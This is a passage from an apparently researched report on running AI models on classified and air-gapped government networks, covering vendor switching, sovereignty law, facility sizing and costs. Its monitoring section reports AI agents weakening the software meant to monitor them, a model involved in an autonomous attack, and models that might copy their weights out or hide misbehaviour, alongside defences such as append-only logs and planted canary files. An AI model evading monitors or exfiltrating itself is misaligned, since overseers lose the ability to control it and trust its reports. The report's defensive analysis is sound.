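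This is one person's estimate, and it compares different models as well as different tools. Others may have had more access, since a GenAI.mil team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. The platform is also unclassified, so the complaint isn't direct evidence about air-gapped networks. Those networks probably have a worse version of the same problem, because every connector between the model and another program needs its own security review, and no connector can call an internet service. Maven is an exception, but Palantir had years to build it around such connections.

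Faults are also harder to report from an isolated network. When Anthropic learned that Claude was refusing unclassified prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, it worked with its partners and the government on a fix. But an analyst in the Virginia hall who gets a wrong answer about a secret report can't send that report to the developer. Somebody has to write an unclassified prompt that produces the same error, which may not appear without the secret details. Even if the developer finds the cause, the fix may have to wait for the next full model. Until then, the agency can only change the model's instructions or warn its users.

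### Moving off Claude

The military's switch away from Claude gives a rough idea of how hard it is to replace a model. Civilian agencies that reached Claude over ordinary networks cut it off almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on February 27, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon's classified systems took far longer. On September 10, more than six months after the order and nine days after the deadline, Michael reported that about 90% of the work had moved.

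The two figures measure different things, since blocking a model is much easier than replacing it. Loading another developer's weights onto the same servers may take only hours or days. Most of the work is in adapting what people fitted to the old model, such as instructions written to handle its quirks or programs that expect its answers in a certain format. The replacement needs its own tests and approvals, and then each tool that depends on it needs checking again. Contractors have to do the same with their products. Their trade associations told the District Court that members would have to reengineer what they sell to the government, and that some members' products contained work produced with Claude.

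Michael's 90% is a spoken estimate, and he didn't define what he was counting. He had argued for removing Anthropic, so he also had reason to present the switch as a success. He said it had "been great", that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found xAI's Grok faster than both. Part of that preference may come from the models' age, since an agency that is removing a supplier is unlikely to install its latest release. Users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude.

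Maven, the largest known use of Claude on classified networks, moved early, which is more informative than the percentage because it means the remaining work was in other systems. That would make sense if Maven's single contractor could change the model once for everybody, while smaller systems each needed their own budget and approval. An agency can shorten any future switch by putting one common interface between its programs and its models, and by keeping a second model tested and ready. The second model uses chips and evaluators' time, and it needs regular real use, because otherwise nobody will know which tools break when the agency switches to it.

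### Who watches the model for misbehavior

Claude Gov's risk scores and OpenAI's red lines mainly address people who ask a model for things they shouldn't, but a model can also misbehave after an innocent request. The District Court noted that models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act as agents with little supervision. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts, so if someone asked an agent to tidy a database and it deleted the wrong records, the prompt would probably still get a low score. The ruling also doesn't identify anyone at the Pentagon who reads the scores.

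Agents can also interfere with monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the software meant to monitor them. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 models became available for government work only weeks after one of them was involved in an autonomous digital attack. When such events happen on a developer's own systems, the people who trained the model can help investigate. On an air-gapped network, the operator's staff, who know the model less well, would have to notice the problem first.

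The air gap makes it harder for an agency to report a model's faults to the developer, but not for the developer to warn the agency. If a developer discovers that a model deceives its users under certain conditions, it can send a warning the same day to every agency that has a copy, though it can't find out whether those conditions occur in an agency's work or recall the model. If an agency makes the discovery, the evidence is probably classified, and the developer may unknowingly keep selling a model with the same fault to everyone else. An agency and its developers could agree in advance on a short unclassified form for such reports, giving the type of behavior and the model version but not the task.

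The draft SL5 standard has no measures specific to a misbehaving model yet. Some of its general measures would still help. For example, the cap on outgoing data would slow a model that tried to copy itself out of the network. The general measures protect less against harm inside the network, where an agent may have access to thousands of secret files and to systems that commanders rely on.

An operator can use ordinary engineering to make its monitoring of AI agents more reliable. It can send the logs to a separate machine where an agent can add entries but can't change or delete them, and require two people to approve any change to the monitoring. It can also plant test cases, such as a file that no honest task would need, and see whether the monitor raises an alarm when an agent opens it. If the network runs models from several developers, the operator can use one company's model to check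 another's work. That helps most if the models make different mistakes, which they may not, because developers train on much of the same text.

Someone still has to interpret the alarms. Los Alamos has some of that expertise because it has worked with OpenAI on safety and on assessing what its models can do. But worry about extreme outcomes doesn't seem to be part of the laboratory's culture. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of its National Security AI Office, told Keating in January 2026 that colleagues didn't discuss how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. "I don't think I've ever had that conversation," he said, in a passage that van der Weij quotes. People can monitor a model carefully without having a view on that question, but they may be less inclined to check whether it is deliberately hiding its behavior.

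Of the three patterns, OpenAI's is the most likely to catch such a model, if its cleared researchers can read full logs and tell colleagues outside what they find. But those researchers would be criticizing their own employer's product, and the agency may not want them reading its traffic. The agency could instead give clearances to independent evaluators. They would need close access to the model to do the job well, so the developer would have to trust several more people near its weights.

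## What makes a facility sovereign

The hall in Virginia is on American soil and runs an American model for an American agency, so the US government needs no foreign government's permission to keep it running. A European defense ministry with an identical hall would be in a weaker position because its chips, cloud software and model would come from companies subject to American law. The ministry would have to work out which of these supplies it could lose and still operate.

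The ministry would depend on others for at least eight things, and each could fail separately and at its own speed:

| Dependency | Who could interrupt it | How soon it would hurt | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power | An enemy with drones or saboteurs; the grid operator | Minutes to hours | Generators, fuel, hardened buildings, a second site |
| Legal control of the operator | The government of the operator's or its parent's home country | Hours to days after an order | An operator with no foreign parent |
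| Staff | A foreign employer that tells them to stop | Hours to days | State employees who can run the system alone |
| Chips and spare parts | The chip company, its manufacturer, or a government that controls exports | Months to years | A stock of spares |
| Firmware and cloud software | The vendor or its government | At once if a license check fails, otherwise weeks to many months | Licenses that don't expire, source code, engineers who can patch it |
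| Encryption keys | Whoever stores or releases the keys | At once, or at the next restart | Keys in hardware that the state holds, with backups |
| Model weights | The developer, if the model runs on its servers | At once; no effect if there is a usable copy on site | A copy on site |
| Later model versions | The developer or its government | Gradually, over months | Developers in more than one country |

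Land and power can be the quickest things for a state to lose, even though they seem easy to secure because the state controls its own territory. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported US military and intelligence work.

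Keeping everything in the home country can add to this danger. After Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine gave up some control over where its government data was stored to avoid losing it. An AWS representative told a French parliamentary hearing under oath that the company helped move more than ten petabytes of data from 42 Ukrainian government bodies out of reach of the bombing (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

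Chips fail much more gradually. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days, or roughly 9% of the chips a year. At that rate, a hall without spares would still have about 98% of its chips working after three months and 83% after two years. Technicians would have to move working chips between machines, because otherwise only about 22% of eight-chip servers would still have all eight working after two years. The real losses may well be smaller, because some of Meta's faults were probably temporary. Even at Meta's rate, spares equal to a fifth of the installed chips would cover two years, which is expensive but feasible.

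Some measures that protect the developer weaken the ministry's control. For example, the chips might need a key from the developer's on-site representative to decrypt the weights. If that person leaves, the model will run until the next restart and then may not load. The ministry's officials could release the key instead, but then the developer would have to trust them.

### What the CLOUD Act can compel

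European politicians worry about the power of American law to make a company hand over data or stop serving a customer. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, concerns only the handover of data. It requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the servers are abroad.

The act doesn't allow bulk searches. To get the content of files or messages, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a crime. The crime doesn't have to be serious, although Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told the National Assembly that it does. The act's limit to serious crime applies to requests that foreign governments make under agreements with the United States. A company can ask the court to weigh foreign laws before enforcing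 a warrant. The act also creates a specific right to object, but only on behalf of countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia.

An air gap matters legally only if it changes who controls the data. If the ministry owns the machines and employs the people who run them, the American vendor has nothing to hand over. If the vendor's own employees run the system, the company may still legally control the data, and an American court could order it to have an employee copy the files. The employee would probably be committing a serious crime in the ministry's country, so the order might fail in practice, but the company would still face conflicting demands from two governments.

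De Bilbao testified that Microsoft cannot provide readable data if the customer alone holds the encryption keys. But two weeks earlier, Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, had told the same inquiry that encryption does not protect against the CLOUD Act, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2026). Microsoft's argument is stronger for stored files, because the act adds no duty to decrypt them and a company without the key can produce only scrambled text. But a model has to process a prompt in plain text to answer it, so Strubel's warning applies to AI running on a vendor's servers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure, but current chips are vulnerable to physical attack.

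A foreign defense ministry should probably worry more about another law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US intelligence agencies compel companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A court approves the program as a whole rather than each target. A ministry's war plans are seldom evidence of a crime, but intelligence agencies routinely seek them.

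Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Google's representative said that American law allows the company to publish only a broad range, such as 0 to 500 requests. AWS said it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to any request. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, replied that if so, the laws would seem to serve no purpose.

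Other governments have similar powers. China's intelligence law obliges Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. A 2023 EU regulation lets authorities in one member state order a cloud company to produce evidence wherever it stores the data. American developers have the same worry about foreign governments when they send models abroad. Brookings warns that even close allies may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how a facility operates.

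### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs. Senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without France's explicit authorization. He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it," according to the trade site PPC Land. ActuIA, a French site that covers AI, quotes him as adding, "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

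Carniaux also said that Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded, and that its published reports showed no European company affected in recent years. Any American cloud company is in the same legal position, so his answer revealed less than much of the commentary suggested. It mattered because companies had rarely acknowledged this so plainly, and because Microsoft's cloud then hosted France's national health data platform.

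Microsoft's later account sounds more reassuring but doesn't contradict him on the law. In May 2026 de Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never given foreign authorities data from a French public-sector customer, that it challenges every such request in court, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would have to comply once it had lost every appeal. De Bilbao did not answer yes or no and offered to reply in writing.

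### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

The second danger is a cutoff caused by sanctions or export controls. In February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, which authorized sanctions on people involved in certain investigations by the International Criminal Court (ICC). The administration then sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally can't provide services to someone under such sanctions.

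In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many Europeans took this as proof that Washington could cut off an international institution. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "sanctioned official" being disconnected, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC itself. In 2026 De Bilbao repeated under oath that Microsoft had not cut off the court, and said she could tell the inquiry nothing more.

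In both accounts, Khan lost his access and the court as a whole kept its service. They leave open whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him, and how much choice either had.

The later case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the ICC, is clearer. The United States sanctioned him on August 20, 2025, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. When Latombe asked whether Guillou could now open a Gmail account, even a private one, Google's representative confirmed that he could not.

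The sanctions applied to the service itself, so storing the data in Europe or encrypting it would not have helped these two men. An air gap would help somewhat, since a vendor can't close an account on a system it can't reach, but the vendor would still have to stop deliveries and support. A defense ministry is a less likely target than a court that Washington openly opposes, but in December 2020 the United States sanctioned the defense procurement agency of Turkey, a NATO ally, over its purchase of Russian air defenses. The sanctions included a ban on export licenses for the agency.

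### What vendors sell as sovereignty

American companies have responded to these fears with new products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) sorts the cloud products into three tiers. In the first, the vendor owns and runs the cloud but adds controls, such as keeping data in the country or letting customers hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest any order to suspend service in Europe, implicitly admitting that they could be subject to one.

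In the second tier, a local company runs the cloud with the vendor's technology. The French defense group Thales does this with Google's software through a company called S3NS. Google owns about 5% of S3NS and has no vote. Google places each update on a quarantine server, and Thales, which can read the code, decides whether and when to install it. The arrangement took five years to qualify under SecNumCloud, ANSSI's standard for clouds that hold sensitive data. Strubel told the inquiry that SecNumCloud offers the strongest protection currently available against foreign laws.

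AWS took a different approach with the European Sovereign Cloud it launched in January 2026. The company owns all of it through German subsidiaries, but staff in the EU run it and have a copy of the source code. Meinhardt and colleagues consider this narrower legal protection than a partner's cloud. In the inquiry's final report, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles*, Chatelain (2026) goes further, arguing that American orders would also bind AWS's foreign subsidiaries and employees, regardless of corporate structure.

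The third tier consists of disconnected systems, which vendors sell mainly for defense, intelligence and critical infrastructure. These come closest to what a ministry needs for classified work. Meinhardt and colleagues could not map many of these systems because they are secret. The researchers also note doubts about how isolated some really are.

Even a local operator needs the vendor's updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months without them. Damien Lucas, who runs the French cloud company Scaleway, told the inquiry he didn't see how anyone could do that, because his own company makes 72 updates a day, many of them for security. Microsoft's technical director in France estimated the risks would take "semesters", or six-month periods, to become serious. Strubel said attackers exploit a third of newly published software flaws on the day of publication. He said the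 situation would quickly become untenable if Europe lost all updates from the United States or China.

Both companies have an interest in their answers, since Scaleway competes with S3NS and Microsoft supplies a similar venture. But they may also have different systems in mind. Lucas's warning fits a cloud that millions of people can reach over the internet. On an air-gapped network, most attackers can't reach the unpatched flaw, so an estimate of many months is more plausible. A foreign intelligence service, the attacker a defense ministry has most reason to fear, could still reach it through an insider or a malicious document.

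AI companies offer other kinds of control. Nvidia sells countries whole computing facilities, which it calls AI factories, and Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where it had led or supported such a project. OpenAI adapts its models to a country's language and needs and can help host them locally, but customers can't inspect or modify the underlying systems. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that all these offers give countries more control over some things but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". Their institute at Stanford has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of them consults for Google, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh on these companies.

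### What would still run after a withdrawal

A buyer can compare all these offers by asking what would still run after one day, three months and two years if a foreign supplier or its government withdrew today.

Buying from several American companies protects a European ministry against a dispute with one of them, but hardly at all against a dispute with the US government. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could turn to other American developers. A European ministry under an American export ban would lose those developers as well, along with Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's software.

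The table below assumes the harder case, in which the supplier's government orders the withdrawal. It also assumes that the weights are on site, no license expires, and the ministry has no spare chips.

| Design | After one day | After three months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's classified cloud region | Everything, but only if the staff stay or the state takes over | Perhaps most of it, with improvised maintenance | Probably nothing the ministry would trust |
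| A foreign vendor's air-gapped system, run by national staff | Everything | Nearly everything, without patches or support | A smaller, unpatched system with an old model |
| A domestic operator with a foreign model | Everything | Everything, with the same model | A patched system with an old model and fewer chips |
| An all-domestic system | Everything | Everything | Everything, including new models, if the chips are domestic too |

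The first design has the widest range of outcomes. The machines are in the country and would keep running even if a company abroad wanted them to stop, but that company employs the people who know how to run them. If the company orders its staff to stop work, the ministry has to persuade them to disobey or take over the building with its own engineers. Latombe asked AWS for a written answer on whether its contracts for the European cloud provide for nationalization. A ministry would want that answer before it signed, and would also want to have rehearsed the takeover.

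National staff solve most of this problem. Google's representative said nobody can disconnect its air-gapped product because it is already fully disconnected. That is true on the first day, provided no license or certificate is about to expire. Some business software stops working or refuses changes when its license file lapses, so a slow withdrawal can become a sudden one. The ministry can easily check for this by setting the clock forward on a test system and seeing what breaks.

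This design fares worse in the two-year column. If developers release a model every four months, the ministry's model would be six releases old. At the failure rate Meta experienced, a sixth of the chips would have failed. The official who authorized the system would soon have to decide whether to renew approval for software with two years of known, unpatched flaws, and might reasonably refuse.

In the third design, a domestic operator maintains its own cloud software, so that official would have an easier decision. The chips would still have foreign firmware that nobody could update. The model would become outdated just as fast, but the operator could load another if a suitable one were available. This design can be the most fragile if the weights aren't on site, because an operator that only passes prompts to a developer's servers abroad would lose the model within seconds.

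The fourth design hardly exists. A consortium led by South Korea's SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter national model from scratch, but on Nvidia's chips. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a study of 185 government-backed projects, it is hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. An "all-domestic" system today usually runs a domestic model on foreign chips. If the supply of those chips stopped, the system would do well for two years, and the state could keep improving its model, but only on a shrinking stock of increasingly outdated hardware. Buying fully domestic chips would remove that limit but probably make the system much slower.

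The test covers only whether a facility keeps running. The state must also be able to inspect and direct a sovereign facility. An air-gapped system might run for years on firmware that nobody in the country has been able to examine, and a supplier's government that wanted to do harm might tamper with the next update rather than withhold it.

### How much independence is worth buying

People often mean different things by "sovereign AI". CNAS counts a project as sovereign if a government backs it with substantial public money for strategic reasons, so a data center full of American chips can qualify. Many companies use the word for systems that run in a particular country under its laws. Meinhardt and colleagues define sovereignty as a state's capacity to make its own deliberate decisions about AI, so a state can have more or less of it. Others mean self-sufficiency. Strubel, who said he distrusts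 the word, divides the subject into resisting cyberattacks, applying one's own laws, and being free to choose technologies.

CNAS and Meinhardt and colleagues both conclude that self-sufficiency is out of reach. More than three-fifths of the projects in CNAS's index disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all the projects involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Even the United States relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from abroad. A country that rejects foreign technology would therefore spend heavily and still end up with weaker models, which is dangerous in defense because an opponent may have better ones.

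The low probability of a cutoff also supports their case. De Bilbao said it would be "suicidal" for Microsoft to cut off Europe, given how much it has invested there. According to AWS, a study that the Dutch justice ministry published in February 2026 judged the events that might interrupt AWS's European cloud to be improbable. Projects are becoming slightly more independent, though from a low base. In CNAS's index, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026.

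Their opponents reply that probability is the wrong measure for defense. A ministry buys weapons for unlikely events, and an ally might withdraw its technology when the ministry needs it most, such as during a war the ally opposes. Chatelain doubts that American companies could refuse an order from Washington, whatever their commercial interests. Strubel argues that a country choosing technology for the next 20 or 30 years shouldn't assume today's alliances will last. He thinks it should consider what power a foreign state would have over it, without guessing that state's intentions. He concedes that European alternatives seldom match the price or performance of foreign ones, but would treat the difference as an investment.

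Britain and France have answered this question differently for nuclear weapons. France builds its own missiles. Britain builds its own warheads and submarines but draws its Trident missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. Britain can fire them without American permission, but in 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, concluded that the force would probably last for months rather than years if the United States withdrew all cooperation. Successive British governments have accepted that risk in exchange for a cheaper and very capable system, while France has paid more to avoid it.

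A middle position is easier to reach with AI, because a ministry can decide separately how long each system must keep working after a cutoff. A translation service might need three months, which is long enough to install another model. A system that helps command forces in wartime should keep working for longer than any war the ministry plans for, even if that means running an older or weaker model. The case for independence at any price is strongest for the command system. It is much weaker for the translation service, because the ministry would pay more every year for a worse product to avoid a few months of inconvenience.

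## Who builds and runs these facilities, how large they are and what they cost

A ministry that knows how long its AI must keep running after a cutoff still has to decide how much computing to buy. The number of chips depends on how much text users want from the model at the busiest time of day. A rough formula is:

*N* = *U* × *T* × *p* / (86,400 × *r*)

*N* is the number of accelerators, the chips that run the model. *U* is the number of users, *T* is the number of tokens the model writes per user per day, and *p* is the ratio of peak to average demand. A day has 86,400 seconds, and *r* is the number of tokens one accelerator can write per second while serving many users at once.

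Suppose 100,000 people, about as many as use Maven, each need a million tokens a day. If the work is spread evenly over an eight-hour day, peak demand is three times the 24-hour average, so *p* is 3. If each accelerator generates 1,000 tokens a second, the agency needs 300 billion divided by 86.4 million, or about 3,500 accelerators. At 2 kilowatts each, they draw about 7 megawatts.

### How the workload changes the answer

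A million tokens is about 750,000 words, far more than anyone reads in a day, so this amount makes sense only for people who have software agents working for them. Someone who asks a chatbot 30 questions a day and gets 500-word answers uses only about 20,000 output tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Meta's employees do average about a million output tokens each a day. It bases this on a report that 85,000 of them used 60 trillion tokens, including input, in a month.

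The speed of the chips varies even more, because the model has to process everything in a request before it can answer. Epoch AI calculated how fast the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. Dividing its totals by the 3.4 million chips gives *r* for each of three kinds of request. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test fleet of over 1,000 chips that runs on about 2 megawatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts per chip.

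| Length of a request | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for 100,000 heavy users | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,900 | 600 | 1.2 megawatts |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,800 | 2,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 128,000 tokens | 150 | 24,000 | 47 megawatts |

Real agents send long requests. In coding tests by Quilici and colleagues, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and produced 413 tokens of output. Typically, over 95% of the input repeated earlier steps, and a well-run system keeps the results of those steps in memory. Epoch AI treated every request as new, so the last row probably overstates the need. But Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the models an agency would want. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. The original guess of 1,000 tokens a second is therefore a reasonable middle value, but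 an agency should measure its own workload before ordering.

If the same 100,000 people only chatted, 12 chips would be enough in theory. In practice, the largest models need more than that just to fit in memory (Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips), and models that reason at length before answering may write ten times as many tokens as the user sees. Even so, two racks of 72 chips each would probably be enough. The agency's decision about agents therefore affects the size of the building far more than the number of staff with accounts does.

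A buyer can also count agents directly. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. In the example, peak demand is about 3.5 million tokens a second. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, that demand equals about 35,000 agents running at once, or 5,000 per megawatt.

That many agents would make it much harder to limit the data leaving the weight enclave. If everything they wrote crossed the boundary, the connection would have to carry about 250 megabits per second, and a thief using that full capacity could copy a terabyte of weights in nine hours. An agency running many agents would have to keep most of their intermediate work inside the enclave and let out only the results.

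### A second site and the price

A system that commanders rely on needs more than one hall. The American Security Project points out that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates everything, including the AI hardware, and that surviving a regional disaster may require a second site hundreds of miles away. Two full-size sites would raise the example's total to about 7,000 chips and 14 megawatts.

Three sites that each carry half the peak load can also handle that load if one is lost, with 5,200 chips in total. The agency saves a quarter of the hardware but has to accredit, guard and staff another building and protect another copy of the weights. It could instead split 3,500 chips between two sites and serve only urgent users if it lost one. This is the cheapest option and may be sensible if analysts could postpone half their work for a few weeks.

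People are also tempted to use spare sites. If demand doubled in a crisis, an agency with two full-size halls could meet it by running both at capacity. It would then have no reserve when an enemy was most likely to attack one of the halls.

All of these designs are small by commercial standards. Epoch AI lists the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. The two halls together would use 1.3% of that power. Amazon's planned expansion for US government customers would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts and cost up to $50 billion.

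These figures imply a price of $32 million to $38 million per megawatt, chips included. The difference is too small to show what secrecy costs, since "up to" $50 billion is a ceiling and the two projects may use different chips. At those prices, 14 megawatts would cost about $450 million to $540 million. Over five years that is roughly $1,000 per user per year, less than half the price of a top ChatGPT subscription at $200 a month. The government hall's full cost would be higher, because the estimate leaves out the developer's fee, the staff and the security work, and guards and shielding cost more per megawatt at a small site. Electricity would add much less, about $10 million a year to run both halls at full power at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

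Published budgets can be a poor guide to hardware costs. CNAS lists a budget of $3.54 billion for an operational government AI cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, close to the size of the example. That would be almost $900,000 per chip. But the budget matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced for its whole digital strategy, so most of it probably went to other things.

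### Why training needs far more

A hall that can serve 100,000 heavy users couldn't train a competitive frontier model fast enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A Blackwell chip running at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, a fairly good rate for training, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hall with 3,500 of these chips would take about two years and three months to complete the run, not including failed runs and experiments.

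The computing used to train frontier models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, the same hall would need more than eleven years to train a model at the frontier a year after Grok 4. A hundred thousand chips could repeat the Grok 4 run in about a month, but only if fast links joined them into a single machine. Inference doesn't need all the chips joined this way, because each group of chips can serve its own users.

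Fine-tuning a finished model on classified documents takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it, so a data hall built for inference can usually do it at night. A state that wants to train its own frontier model on secret data would need a site as large as those used by commercial developers, and only a few governments could pay for one.

### American clouds that vendors own

Most classified computing that American agencies rent comes from data centers that cloud companies own and run solely for the government. The CIA started this arrangement in 2013 with a $600 million contract for Amazon. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, a group of data centers that work as one cloud, in 2014. It opened a Secret region in 2017 and added a second region at each level between 2018 and 2025. Claude became available on the Pentagon's Secret networks through Amazon's cloud.

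Amazon is still adding customers at these levels. In June 2026 it announced a separate Secret cloud for defense contractors, who had previously needed to build their own systems for classified work. Northrop Grumman was named as the first user. The agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons also authorized an Amazon environment for secret nuclear data, the first cloud to get that approval across the agency.

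Amazon announced the much larger expansion on November 24, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025), and said it would break ground in 2026. MeriTalk reported that the company gave no locations or detailed schedule. There seems to be no public confirmation that construction has begun. The 1.3 gigawatts also include Amazon's cloud for unclassified government data, so the classified share could be anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the total.

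*AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Amazon and Nvidia announced a second plan on August 26, 2026, for government "AI factories" with 100,000 Nvidia chips for work at Impact Level 6 and above. Amazon gave no sites, price or opening date for this part. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the facilities would need about 200 megawatts. By the formula's middle estimate, they could serve 2.9 million heavy users, roughly the War Department's entire workforce, including reservists. Few of those people have both a clearance and a reason to use a Secret network. The plan makes more sense if the companies expect large fleets of agents, constant analysis of video and sensor data, or some training.

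Microsoft opened a Top Secret cloud in 2021. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that the company had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for American intelligence agencies, after 18 months of work that included refitting an existing supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, although it still needed testing and accreditation. Microsoft already had the data centers, the cleared staff and a close partnership with OpenAI, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

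Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that can run in a customer's own building. In April 2024 the company announced that it was authorized to host Secret and Top Secret work. Google, a partner or the customer can operate the system, which makes it easier to export than a cloud region Google owns.

Amazon has since copied the idea. It sells equipment called AI Factories for use in a customer's own data center, and advertises it to governments for data at every classification level. The customer provides the space and power, but Amazon still manages the machines. An agency with a suitable accredited hall could save much of the construction time this way, but it would depend on the vendor almost as much as if it had rented a region.

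### Contractors, public laboratories and military land

The cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos want to split the work, according to their joint release of July 30, 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would supply the AI cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would be the integrator, a firm that connects other companies' products and gets them approved. It would handle accreditation, cyber operations and delivery to intelligence and defense agencies. The release doesn't name a site, a customer or a sum of money.

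The agreement between CoreWeave and Leidos wasn't binding when they announced it. It depended on definitive agreements that nobody had yet signed, according to a CoreWeave filing cited in The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced a signing since. CoreWeave had passed 1 gigawatt of active power by early 2026, so it has far more computing than the example needs. The Next Web concluded that the constraint was clearance, and Leidos has long experience with it. CoreWeave also has a clear reason to want the deal, since its business depends on a few very large customers.

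Leidos already has a related contract, a $454.9 million award to modernize the Air Force's Cloud One platform, which ASDNews (2026) reported in March 2026. The platform runs across the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. An integrator in this position can move work between vendors, as Palantir did when it changed the models in Maven. The risk is that the agency becomes dependent on the integrator instead of on one cloud company.

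Some agencies keep their own data centers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2025) announced an agreement worth $931 million over ten years to modernize the Defense Information Systems Agency's sites. The modernized system combines several clouds, and AI is only one of its uses. The clearest working case with a frontier model is Los Alamos, a laboratory that the Energy Department owns and a contractor runs. Its Venado supercomputer has about three-quarters as many accelerators as the example facility, although they are older and scientists also use them for other work.

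A July 2025 executive order told the Pentagon to find sites on its bases that private companies could lease for data centers. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres on five bases, from California to New Jersey. The developers would pay for construction and could sell the computing commercially, so a data center on military land need not serve the military. The order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power, which is 14 times the power of the single hall in the example. A classified hall would therefore be a small part of such a site. It would be farther from the public but would still need the same approvals as a hall elsewhere. No classified hall seems to be operating under one of these leases yet.

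| American program | Owner and operator | Classification | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's existing regions | Amazon | Secret and Top Secret | $600 million in the CIA's 2013 contract | Working since 2014 |
| Amazon's expansion | Amazon | Unclassified to Top Secret | Up to $50 billion | Announced November 2025 |
| Amazon and Nvidia's AI factories | Amazon, with Nvidia's technology | Level 6 and above | Not public | Announced August 2026 |
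| Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Microsoft | Top Secret | Not public | Working since 2021 |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | Varies by customer | Secret and Top Secret | Not public | Authorized by April 2024 |
| CoreWeave and Leidos | CoreWeave's cloud, with Leidos as integrator | Intelligence held in SCIFs | Not public | Plan of July 2026, apparently without a definitive agreement |
| Venado at Los Alamos | Energy Department; a contractor runs the laboratory | Classified nuclear work | Not public for the AI work | Running a frontier model since 2025 |
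| Leases on Air Force bases | Private developers on federal land | None by default | Developers pay | Offered October 2025 |

The Pentagon mostly buys cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle through a joint contract from December 2022. Agencies may order up to $9 billion in services under the contract, but that limit is not the cost of the facilities.

### Australia, France and the buyers of Google's cloud

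Australia has the closest foreign equivalent to the CIA's arrangement. In July 2024 the government announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years on a Top Secret cloud for its intelligence agencies and military. An Australian subsidiary of Amazon is to build and run three data centers at secret locations, and the government expected them to be in use by 2027. The contract covers general cloud services, so its value is a poor guide to the cost of AI computing.

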